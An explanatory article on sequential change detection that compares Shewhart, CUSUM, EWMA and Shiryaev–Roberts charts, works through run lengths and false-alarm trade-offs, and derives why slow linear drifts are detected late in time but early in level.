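# Sequential change detection and its power against slow trends

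## What does it mean to detect a change while the data are still arriving?

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting changes in a process while observations are still coming in. For example, a factory measures a part every hour, or a health agency counts infections every week, and after each new number someone has to decide whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data. The methods began in industrial quality control, and analysts now apply them to epidemics, computer networks, earthquakes and financial markets.

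In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) reduce the problem to a decision maker who watches a random process and tries to detect a change in its statistical properties. The decision maker does not know when the change will happen, or whether it will.

### The basic terms

Measurements vary a little even when nothing is wrong, because no process repeats itself exactly. A process is *in control* when it varies only by this usual noise around a fixed level. Its *baseline* consists of that level, the in-control mean, and the size of the noise, the standard deviation σ. A machine that fills bottles might have a baseline mean of 500 millilitres and a σ of 2 millilitres. We assume for now that the analyst knows the baseline exactly and that each observation is independent of the last. Both assumptions often fail outside a factory, and much of the analysis depends on them.

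The simplest departure from the baseline is a *step*, a sudden and lasting change of the mean by δ standard deviations. If the filling machine's mean jumps to 502 millilitres and stays there, δ is 1. In a *linear drift*, the mean moves by θ standard deviations with every observation. A machine whose mean fill rises by 0.02 millilitres with each bottle drifts at θ = 0.01 and reaches 502 millilitres after 100 bottles.

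The *run length* of a detector is the number of observations until it signals. It varies from one run to the next, so statisticians mostly work with averages. The *in-control average run length*, written ARL0, is the average number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the start of a real change and the alarm. Users want a long ARL0 and a short detection delay.

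Both quantities are measured in observations, so their length in time depends on how often the data arrive. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a delay of 60 observations is two months for daily data and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. For a statistic that a government publishes once a year, the same delay is 60 years.

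### The Shewhart chart

The oldest detector, the Shewhart chart, plots the observations in order, with a centre line at the baseline mean and a control limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. It signals as soon as a single point falls outside the limits.

For normally distributed data, each in-control observation has a 0.0027 chance of falling more than three standard deviations (σ) from the mean and triggering a false alarm. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) gives the general rule that this average wait, called ARL0, is one divided by the chance of a false alarm at each point. If the mean steps up by one σ, the upper limit is only two σ above the new mean, so the chance of a signal at each point rises to about 0.023 and the average wait falls to about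 44 observations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists average waits of 155 observations for a step of half a σ, about 6 for two σ and 2 for three σ.

Individual waiting times vary widely around these averages. Half of all false alarms come within the first 257 observations, and about one in ten one-sigma steps goes undetected for more than 100 observations.

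The three-sigma limit is a convention. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute's engineering statistics handbook, calls the usual risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and bases the choice on how much risk the managers of a process will accept. The figure of 370 also assumes a normal distribution. In NIST's example of a count that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the chance of a false alarm at the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009, or roughly one every 110 observations.

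A more serious limitation is that whether the chart signals today depends only on today's point. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates this with 15 simulated values. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50 and a σ of 5, and the last eight come after the mean has jumped by about 1.3σ. All eight of the later values lie above the centre line, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the process were still in control. But none lies above the upper limit of 65, so the chart does not signal.

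One remedy is to add rules that signal on suspicious patterns, such as a long run of points on one side of the centre line. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules sharply cut the time between false alarms. The Shewhart chart needs little remedy for large, sudden faults. Xie and colleagues cite a proof by Pollak and Krieger that, for a given false-alarm rate, it gives the best possible chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. Older observations are useful when the change is small.

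### Why fewer false alarms cost delay

Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, describe the dilemma in plain words: the wish to detect a change quickly makes one "trigger-happy", while too much wariness means a long delay once the change is real. With a Shewhart chart the user settles the matter by moving the limits. The same arithmetic as before, for independent normal data, gives these averages:

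| Control limits | Observations to a false alarm (ARL0) | Observations to signal a step of 0.5σ | Step of 1σ | Step of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2σ | 22 | 14 | 6 | 1.2 |
| ±2.5σ | 81 | 41 | 15 | 1.4 |
| ±3σ | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |
| ±3.5σ | 2,149 | 724 | 161 | 3.2 |

Widening the alarm limits from ±3σ to ±3.5σ makes false alarms nearly six times rarer, but it also delays detection. On average, the delay is about one extra observation for a three-sigma step and well over 500 for a half-sigma step.

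Every detection rule faces this trade-off, because any stretch of observations that might follow a change might also, with some smaller probability, come from a process in control. A detection rule amounts to a list of the stretches at which to raise the alarm. Making false alarms rarer means removing some stretches from the list, and since the same stretches also occur after real changes, some true alarms then come later. A better rule can give both fewer false alarms and faster detection than a worse one, and the CUSUM and EWMA charts do so compared with the Shewhart chart on small steps by using past observations. But each of them has its own threshold, and setting it involves the same trade-off.

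Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms in a simulation with a step of only 0.1σ at observation 500, too small to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 2 signals 60 observations after the step. A threshold of 1 would have detected the step sooner, but the chart had already given a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 is partly luck. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a step of the same size at the same point with a different statistic and threshold, and their detector takes about 500 observations to signal. Because a single run is a poor guide to performance, detectors are compared on averages over many runs.

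### Monitoring and looking back

Everything so far concerns monitoring, where the decision at each moment can use only the observations up to that moment. An analyst with a completed record can instead use *change-point analysis* to estimate when, and by how much, the series changed, or a *trend test* to check whether it rises or falls over time. Both methods can compare the data on either side of any candidate date. Someone who is monitoring has plenty of data from before a change but, when an alarm would be most useful, hardly any from after it.

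False alarms also have to be measured differently. An analyst who tests a finished record once, at the 5 percent level, has a 5 percent risk of finding a change when there is none. Monitoring repeats the test with each new observation and has no natural end. A three-sigma Shewhart chart on a process that never changes has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in its first 1,000 observations, and if it runs long enough a false alarm is certain. An overall error probability is therefore of little use, and ARL0 is used instead. For the same reason, an analyst who takes a trend test designed for a finished record, reruns it each year with the new data, and sounds the alarm at the first p-value below 0.05 has a much higher than 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

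### A step and a drift to the same level

The sketch below shows two processes that leave their baseline at the same moment. The mean of the first (solid line) steps up by one σ immediately. The mean of the second (circles) drifts up at θ = 0.01 and reaches the same level 100 observations later.

```
mean, in σ
1.0 |          +---------------------------------------o
0.8 |          |                               o
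0.6 |          |                       o
0.4 |          |               o
0.2 |          |       o
0.0 |----------+
    +----------+-------------------+-------------------+
               0                  50                 100
                   observations since the change began
```

Averaged over the 100 observations, the drifting mean is half as far from the baseline as the stepped mean. The drift is much harder to detect than that factor of two suggests, especially early on.

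The evidence for a change from a single observation can be measured by the ratio of how probable that value is if the change has happened to how probable it is if it has not. A ratio above 1 favours a change. Across independent observations the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the running sum of these log-likelihood ratios measures the total evidence. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study a mean that grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic wave. They show that each observation contributes, on average, the square of the current shift divided by 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. For normal data with constant noise, the same expression holds whatever path the mean takes, so it also applies to a linear trend.

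The square does the harm. An observation whose mean has moved a tenth as far carries a hundredth of the evidence. Every observation after the one-sigma step contributes 0.5 on average. The tenth observation of the drift, when the mean has moved by 0.1σ, contributes 0.005. The totals run as follows:

| Observations since the change began | Drifting mean, in σ | Total evidence from the step | Total evidence from the drift |
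|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 50 | 16.9 |

After ten observations, the step has typically multiplied the odds in favour of a change by about 150 (the exponential of 5), while the drift has raised them by about 2 percent, too little to act on. The drift takes 67 observations to provide as much evidence as the step does in ten, and by then the mean has already moved two thirds of the full distance. Half of the evidence from the drift's 100 observations comes from roughly the last 20.

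These numbers overstate the detector's performance, since they assume an observer who knows in advance when the drift would begin and how steep it would be. But a drift that continues at the same rate will eventually be detected. The total evidence for it grows roughly with the cube of the time elapsed, while the evidence for a step grows only in proportion to that time. The practical question for a steady drift is therefore how far the process will have moved by the time the alarm comes.

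### A short history

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 adds up log-likelihood ratios, one observation at a time, until the sum is high enough to accept one hypothesis or low enough to accept the other. For independent, identically distributed data, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call this optimality "extraordinary". However, Wald's test chooses between two fixed hypotheses, and a monitored process may switch from one to the other partway through. E. S. Page dealt with that case in 1954 with the CUSUM chart, which accumulates deviations from the baseline, and S. W. Roberts introduced a chart of "geometric moving averages",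 now known as the EWMA chart, in 1959 (both dates are from the references of *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016)). Veeravalli and Banerjee note that Shewhart and Page wanted schemes that were easy to use and worked well. Proofs that some of these schemes were optimal came later.

Slow trends matter because a process can move far from its baseline before any single observation looks unusual, and by then the change may be hard or impossible to reverse. One concern is that people's influence over the economy, culture, the state and the development of AI may erode without any sudden change that people would notice.

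## How do CUSUM and EWMA charts add up small deviations?

A step too small to push any single observation over a three-sigma limit still raises every observation that follows it. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts detect such steps by combining many observations into one running number. To update either chart, an analyst needs only the previous value of that number and the newest observation.

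From here on, x_t is observation t with the in-control mean subtracted and the result divided by σ. An in-control process then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a step of size δ moves the mean to δ.

### The CUSUM chart

After a step, the plain sum of all the observations grows by δ per observation on average, so the step should eventually stand out. But the sum also wanders when nothing has changed, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures. Its standard deviation is the square root of the number of observations, so it is 10 after 100 observations and 100 after 10,000. A limit wide enough for a long quiet record would delay detection of a new step for a long time.

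The CUSUM chart makes two changes to the plain sum. It subtracts an allowance k from every observation, and it goes back to zero whenever the result would be negative:

```
C_t = max(0, C_{t-1} + x_t − k),   starting from C_0 = 0
```

The chart signals when C_t exceeds a threshold h. This version detects upward steps. To detect downward steps as well, the analyst runs a second sum on −x_t with the same k and h.

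The allowance comes from the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose an observation comes either from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean δ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − δ)²/2), so the logarithm of their ratio is

```
log [f1(x) / f0(x)] = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ (x − δ/2)
```

Adding up the evidence for a step of size δ therefore means adding up x − δ/2, as the CUSUM does with k = δ/2. The constant factor δ only changes the scale of the threshold. The two bell curves cross at δ/2, so an observation is more probable after the step than before it only if it is above that point.

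For a target step of one σ, k is 0.5, a common default. The increment then averages −0.5 while the process is in control and +0.5 after the step. A CUSUM of 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁵, or about 150 to 1 in favour of a step.

The reset at zero matters because the allowance keeps pulling the sum down while the process mean hasn't shifted. Without a reset, the sum would be near −500 after 1,000 observations with no shift. After a one-sigma step, it would then take about 1,000 more observations to bring the sum back to zero.

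The reset also deals with not knowing when the change began. Xie and colleagues show that the CUSUM is the log-likelihood ratio for whichever start time fits the data best. When the sum falls to zero, no start time up to that point is more plausible than no change, so the chart can discard the earlier data. After an alarm, the natural estimate of when the change began is the first observation after the last zero.

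### The EWMA chart

The EWMA chart plots a weighted average of the newest observation and the previous value of the average:

```
z_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) z_{t-1},   starting from z_0 = 0
```

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that the newest observation has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. With λ = 0.1, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081.

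For independent observations, the variance of z_t is the sum of the squared weights, a geometric series that approaches λ/(2 − λ). The control limits therefore lie at

```
± L √( λ / (2 − λ) )
```

where L does the work of the "three" in three-sigma limits. In the first few observations the true variance is smaller, by a factor of 1 − (1 − λ)^(2t). Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, recommends the exact, narrower limits for that period because they make early detection much faster.

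A smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory. The EWMA has the same variance as an ordinary average of (2 − λ)/λ observations, so λ = 0.5 smooths the data about as much as an average of 3 observations, λ = 0.1 as much as one of 19, and λ = 0.03 as much as one of 66. An observation's weight halves with each new observation at λ = 0.5, but takes about 23 new observations to halve at λ = 0.03. At λ = 1, the EWMA uses only the latest observation, and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart.

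### Both charts by hand

The table runs both charts on twelve invented values. The first four come from a process in control, and the last eight follow a step of one σ. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and h = 5. The EWMA has λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, which puts its upper limit at 0.65.

| Observation | Value x | Previous C + x − 0.5 | CUSUM C | EWMA z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0 | −0.04 |
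| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 5 (step begins) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 6.4 | **6.4** | **0.75** |

Both charts signal at observation 12, the eighth after the step. A three-sigma Shewhart chart would not have signaled, since the largest value is 2.1. The CUSUM is last at zero at observation 4, so the estimated start of the change is observation 5, which is correct. Without the reset, the sum would have been −2.4 after four observations and only 4.0 after twelve, below the threshold.

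The sixth and tenth values show how the charts respond to a weak observation during a real change. The value 0.2 is below the allowance, so it lowers the CUSUM from 0.9 to 0.6 rather than resetting it to zero. The eight values after the step happen to average 1.3, above their true mean of 1, which makes the change a little easier to detect in this example.

### How long a CUSUM takes

The exact average run length of a CUSUM requires numerical computation, but David Siegmund found an approximation that fits on one line. For a one-sided chart on a process that has stepped by δ,

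```
ARL ≈ [ exp(2ab) − 2ab − 1 ] / (2a²),   with a = k − δ and b = h + 1.166
```

Setting δ = 0 gives ARL0. Bourazas describes the approximation as quite accurate for k up to about 1.

For k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. With no change, a is 0.5, 2ab is 6.166 and its exponential is about 476.3. The formula then gives (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 observations to a false alarm. After a one-sigma step, a is −0.5 and the exponential falls to about 0.002, so the formula gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 observations to detection. The numerical tables in the manual for the statistics software SAS give 931 and 10.4.

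Running an upward and a downward sum together adds their false-alarm rates, which halves ARL0 to 465. The delay in detecting a real step hardly changes, because the sum on the wrong side almost never signals first.

The same SAS tables show what a higher threshold costs. These are average run lengths for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5:

| Threshold h | No change (ARL0) | Step of 0.25σ | Step of 0.5σ | Step of 1σ | Step of 2σ |
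|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 39 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 77 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 251 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection of a one-sigma step by only two observations. This trade-off is much better than the Shewhart chart's, where making false alarms about six times rarer nearly quadruples the delay for the same step.

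Raising h delays detection much more when the step δ is smaller than the allowance k, as Siegmund's formula shows. When δ is larger than k, the sum climbs on average, and the delay grows linearly with h. When δ equals k, the sum tends neither up nor down on average, and the delay is about (h + 1.166)². When δ is smaller than k, the allowance still pulls the sum towards zero, so the chart has to wait for a run of unusually high observations, and the delay grows exponentially with h, just as ARL0 does. A slowly drifting mean starts in this last case because its shift is at first smaller than k.

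### Choosing which step to look for

A smaller k helps detect small steps, but at a given false-alarm rate it requires a larger h, which slows the response to large steps. Two designs from the SAS tables have almost the same ARL0, 737 and 716 observations. The first, with k = 0.25 and h = 8, suits a target step of 0.5σ, and the second, with k = 1 and h = 2.5, suits one of 2σ. The first chart detects a 0.5σ step after 29 observations on average, and the second after 68. For a 2σ step, the averages are 5.2 and 3.3.

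So no single CUSUM is best for steps of every size. For a step of exactly 2k, though, no other chart with the same ARL0 has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM with reference value k. Bourazas shows that the Shewhart chart is itself a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which signals exactly when an observation exceeds three σ, so it is the right chart for a step of six σ. Analysts often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side to cover both large and small steps.

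Choosing k also means deciding which changes matter. In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) argue that the aim in a growing number of applications should be to find changes of practical importance. They object to the assumption, common in research on control charts, that users want to detect every shift as quickly as possible, however small.

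### How memory affects the EWMA

Setting the weight λ involves the same choice as setting k. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, computed average run lengths for ten values of λ, adjusting L each time to keep ARL0 at 500. The table gives four of their charts and the two-sided SAS figures for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, which has a slightly lower ARL0.

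| Step | Shewhart (λ = 1) | EWMA, λ = 0.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.1 | EWMA, λ = 0.03 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ARL0) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 374 | 255 | 106 | 76.7 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 201 | 88.8 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 38.0 |
| 1σ | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 7.26 | 3.63 | 4.36 | 5.99 | 4.01 |
| 3σ | 2.15 | 1.93 | 2.87 | 4.03 | 2.57 |

An EWMA chart with λ = 0.03 takes 76.7 observations on average to detect a quarter-sigma step, while one with λ = 0.5 takes 255. For a two-sigma step, the chart with λ = 0.5 is faster, averaging 3.63 observations compared with 5.99 for λ = 0.03.

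The control limits explain both results. With λ = 0.03, the limit is 0.30. A quarter-sigma step eventually raises the average to about 0.25, and noise soon pushes it over the limit. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 1.77, which an average fluctuating around 0.25 rarely reaches. After a two-sigma step, both averages will eventually cross their limits, so what matters is how soon they do. Ignoring noise, the EWMA equals δ(1 − (1 − λ)^t) at t observations after a step of δ. For the two-sigma step, it crosses the limit at the sixth observation with λ = 0.03 and at the fourth with λ = 0.5.

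Lucas and Saccucci also list the best λ for each step size. At an ARL0 of 500, it is 0.05 for a step of 0.5σ, between 0.12 and 0.15 for 1σ, about 0.37 for 2σ and nearly 0.7 for 3σ. Textbooks of the time often suggested values between 0.25 and 0.5, which suit steps of about 2σ. Others chose the λ that best forecast the next observation in past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagree with this approach, because a chart has to guard against future shifts that the past data may not contain. They recommend that users first fix ARL0 and the step they most want to catch, then look up λ and L, and check how the chart performs against other steps.

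With the best λ, reducing false alarms again adds fairly little delay. Raising ARL0 from 100 to 5,000 lengthens the shortest possible average delay for a half-sigma step from 17.3 observations to 47.7.

The CUSUM in the table is slow to detect the smallest step only because its allowance, k, is set for a step of one σ. With k = 0.125 and a threshold that gives a two-sided ARL0 of 500, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 83 observations for a quarter-sigma step, close to the 76.7 of the long-memory EWMA. Lucas and Saccucci also compared the two kinds of chart extensively and concluded that their average run lengths are similar.

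Srivastava and Wu (1993), in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found the EWMA less efficient than both the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure when ARL0 is large and the change comes after a long quiet period. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is closely related to the CUSUM, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start times instead of taking the largest.

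The EWMA also has a weakness that measures of average performance don't show. It has no reset, so its average may be near the lower limit when an upward step arrives. If we ignore noise, with λ = 0.03 and a one-sigma step, an average that starts at zero passes the upper limit after 12 observations, while one that starts at the lower limit takes 21. A CUSUM never falls below zero, so zero is its worst starting point.

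### Changes at start-up and changes later on

Most of the run lengths so far are *zero-state* figures, which assume that the step is already present when monitoring begins. *Steady-state* figures assume that the step arrives after the chart has run for a while. They are usually more realistic, since few processes change just as monitoring begins. The choice makes little difference for the plain EWMA. Lucas and Saccucci found that the two figures differed by less than 2 percent at an ARL0 of 5,000 and by about 10 percent at an ARL0 of 100.

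For other designs the difference can be large, and it is easy to build a chart that detects changes quickly only at start-up. A *head start*, for example, begins the chart partway to its limit, in case the process is already off target. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual of a software package for control charts, reprints figures for an EWMA with λ = 0.03. Starting halfway to the limit cuts the average delay for a half-sigma step from 29.3 observations to 18.4, while ARL0 falls from 500 to 406. The benefit fades as the chart runs, so a head start doesn't help detect a change that comes much later.

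Knoth and colleagues argue that the same confusion has misled a line of research. Since the 1990s, and mostly in the years just before their critique, statisticians have proposed dozens of charts that combine past observations in more elaborate ways. The *double EWMA* feeds the output of one EWMA into a second, and the *triple EWMA* adds a third. Papers on these charts usually report that they detect small steps faster than the plain EWMA does.

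The first of the critique's two objections concerns the weights. In a double EWMA, an observation from j samples ago has weight λ²(j + 1)(1 − λ)^j, which at first rises with age. With λ = 0.1, an observation from eight or nine samples ago counts almost four times as much as the newest one. This does no harm when the step is present from the start, because every observation comes from the changed process. When the step comes later, the chart gives most weight to data from before it.

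The other objection is that the comparisons were unfair. They typically used the same λ for both charts, although a double EWMA with λ = 0.1 smooths the data about as much as a plain EWMA with λ = 0.05. For a step of 0.22σ at start-up and an ARL0 of 200, the double EWMA takes 57 observations on average to signal with λ = 0.1, and the plain EWMA takes 69. With λ = 0.05, the plain EWMA also takes 57.

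Knoth and colleagues then compared the matched charts for steps at start-up and for steps that arrive after a long quiet period, again at an ARL0 of 200:

| Step | Double EWMA, at start-up | Plain EWMA, at start-up | Triple EWMA, later | Double EWMA, later | Plain EWMA, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22σ | 57.3 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| 0.67σ | 10.7 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| 1.12σ | 4.7 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 8.4 |

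The double and plain EWMA charts are practically equal at detecting a step present at start-up. When the step occurs later, the plain chart is faster at every step size. Its lead is slight for the smallest step and grows with step size. At 2.24σ, the plain chart takes 4.0 observations, the double 6.3 and the triple 8.5. Even the plain chart is slower for later steps than at start-up in this comparison, because Knoth and colleagues used the exact limits, which are narrow at first.

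The *progressive mean* chart is the extreme case of long memory, giving equal weight to every observation since monitoring began. The more years pass before a change, the less the data after it shift the average. Knoth and colleagues found that the double version, which averages those averages, works only if the change comes within about the first five observations. They conjecture that its detection delay grows without limit as the change begins later.

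## How fast can any detector respond at a given false-alarm rate?

No detector is the fastest for every possible change. A rule that always raises the alarm at observation 100 has no delay if the change comes at observation 100, but it is useless for any later change. Statisticians therefore fix ARL0 and compare detectors by their worst-case delay.

### Two versions of the worst case

Gary Lorden proposed the stricter version in 1971. For each possible time of change, he averaged the delay over the observations after the change, assuming the earlier observations were those that would slow the detector most. Lorden's delay is the largest of these averages.

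*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) uses a milder criterion than Lorden's. It averages the delay over the observations before the change as well as after it, excluding runs with a false alarm before the change. It takes the worst case only over the time of the change, so Pollak's delay is never longer than Lorden's.

Lorden's and Pollak's measures of delay can differ for an EWMA chart, because its average may be near the limit opposite the shift when the shift occurs. That rare situation determines the chart's delay under Lorden's criterion but has little weight under Pollak's. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the two delays are equal for a CUSUM, which starts from its worst value, and that the worst case is a change at the first observation.

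Lorden proved that the CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as ARL0 grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it achieves the shortest delay at every ARL0. Both proofs assume independent observations, a known baseline and a step of known size.

The main rival to the CUSUM is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, whose sum of likelihood ratios, R, has a simple update:

```
R_n = (1 + R_{n-1}) × f1(x_n) / f0(x_n),   starting from R_0 = 0
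```

The 1 adds the newest observation as another possible start of the change. Albert Shiryaev had solved a version of the problem in which the change has the same small probability of arriving at each observation. His solution becomes this procedure as that probability shrinks to zero.

Whether the CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure responds faster depends on how delay is measured. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) compares their delays at the same false-alarm rates. With an ARL0 of 500 and a step of 0.1σ, the worst-case delay is 166 observations for the CUSUM and 209 for Shiryaev–Roberts. If the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts, Shiryaev–Roberts is provably optimal and takes 129 observations, compared with 141 for the CUSUM.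 For a one-sigma step, the procedures differ by less than one observation in either setting.

### How much evidence an alarm needs

The average evidence from each observation after a change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distributions after and before the change. For a normal step, it equals δ²/2. It depends only on the two distributions, so no choice of detector can increase it.

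The false-alarm rate determines how much evidence a detector has to wait for. Suppose a detector usually signals within n observations of a change, at a point where the likelihood ratio is no higher than 20. Data with a ratio of at most 20 occur in a process in control at least one twentieth as often as they do after the change. The detector must therefore also signal in about one in twenty stretches of n observations when nothing has changed. But with a given ARL0, the chance of a false alarm in such a stretch is only about n/ARL0. To detect changes reliably within n observations, the detector therefore has to wait until the likelihood ratio is around ARL0/n, which means evidence of about log(ARL0) − log(n). (All logarithms here are natural.)

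When ARL0 is extremely large, log(n) is negligible beside log(ARL0). Dividing the required evidence by the evidence per observation then gives the standard formula for the best possible delay:

```
delay ≈ log(ARL0) / divergence = 2 log(ARL0) / δ²   for a normal step
```

Xie and colleagues credit this lower bound to Lorden for his own criterion and to Tze Leung Lai for Pollak's. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures are both *first-order* optimal, meaning that the ratio of their delay to the bound approaches 1 as ARL0 grows.

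The formula can be far off at practical false-alarm rates. The table compares it with the exact CUSUM delays that Moustakides and colleagues computed. The column between them keeps the log(n) term by solving n = 2 log(ARL0/n)/δ² for n. This correction is a rough rule based on the argument above, not a theorem.

| ARL0 | Step | 2 log(ARL0)/δ² | With log(ARL0/n) | Exact CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
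| 500 | 1σ | 12.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 0.5σ | 49.7 | 24 | 25.4 |
| 500 | 0.1σ | 1,243 | 192 | 166 |
| 10,000 | 1σ | 18.4 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5σ | 73.7 | 43.5 | 48.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1σ | 1,842 | 572 | 605 |

A lower limit cannot be 1,243 observations, because a chart with an ARL0 of 500 signals after 500 observations on average even when there is no change. The formula is least accurate for small steps, because the delay is then a large fraction of ARL0 and log(n) is no longer negligible.

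### Changes that keep developing

Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, observe that an extensive literature on sequential detection assumes an abrupt change, while most work on gradual change deals with a fixed set of observations. The results for a known step don't carry over directly to a drift, because once a drift begins, each observation provides more information about it than the one before.

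Liang and colleagues generalise the bound to such cases. Let g(n) be the total evidence that the first n observations after a change provide on average. Their theorem states that, as ARL0 grows, the best worst-case delay under either criterion approaches the n that solves

```
g(n) = log(ARL0)
```

For a step, g(n) is nδ²/2, and the equation gives the earlier formula. The theorem assumes independent observations and, like the earlier results, a known baseline. A CUSUM that searches only a sufficiently long recent window for the start of the change attains the bound when the path of the mean after the change is known. A related procedure attains it when the path has an unknown parameter that the detector must estimate, such as a growth rate.

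For a linear drift, the equation takes only a few lines to solve. At the i-th observation after the drift begins, the mean has moved by θi, so that observation adds (θi)²/2 to the evidence. The sum of the squares from 1 to n is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, or about n³/3 when n is large. Therefore

```
g(n) = (θ²/2) × (1² + 2² + ... + n²) ≈ θ²n³/6

θ²n³/6 = log(ARL0)

n ≈ (6 log(ARL0) / θ²)^(1/3)
```

With an ARL0 of 500 and θ = 0.01, log(ARL0) is 6.21 and n is about 72.

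This cube-root law is older than the general theorem. In *Detecting a Change in Regression*, Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999) proved the same kind of bound for normal data whenever the evidence grows roughly as a power of n, with the linear trend as the case where the power is 3. They also proved that a detector can attain the bound without knowing the slope, or even that the trend is linear, as long as the shift keeps growing. Their procedure estimates the mean of each observation using the previous observation.

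That last asymptotic guarantee can mean little in practice, because a single observation is a very noisy estimate of the mean. The noise lowers the average evidence per observation from (θi)²/2 to about (θi)²/2 − 1/2, which is negative until the mean has moved by σ. For a drift of θ = 0.01, the statistic would tend downwards for the first 100 observations, longer than the 72 that the law gives for the entire detection. The guarantee becomes relevant only when ARL0 is so large that the alarm would come long after the mean had passed one σ.

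### Late in time, early in level

The slope enters the cube-root law as θ^(−2/3). A drift that is ten times slower therefore takes 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as long to detect. Multiplying the delay by the slope gives the distance the mean has moved by the time of the alarm:

```
θn ≈ (6 θ log(ARL0))^(1/3)
```

The distance the mean has moved when the alarm comes is proportional to the cube root of the slope, so a drift one-tenth as steep has moved the mean only about 0.46 times as far. The slower drift takes longer to detect, but the mean has moved less by then because the detector has more observations to average at each level.

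The next table gives both quantities for an ARL0 of 500. The last two columns again replace log(ARL0) with log(ARL0/n).

| Slope θ | Delay by the cube-root law | Shift of the mean by then | Delay with log(ARL0/n) | Shift of the mean by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.55σ | 13 | 1.3σ |
| 0.01 | 72 | 0.72σ | 51 | 0.51σ |
| 0.001 | 334 | 0.33σ | 182 | 0.18σ |
| 0.0001 | 1,551 | 0.16σ | 436 | 0.04σ |

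A slow drift does less harm than a fast one if the damage depends on how far the mean has moved by the time someone acts, but more harm if the damage builds up for as long as the process is off target. The accumulated deviation up to the alarm is θn²/2, which by the cube-root law is about 26 for θ = 0.01 and 56 for θ = 0.001, in units of σ times observations. If the response has to come before a fixed date, a detector may signal too late even if the shift is still small.

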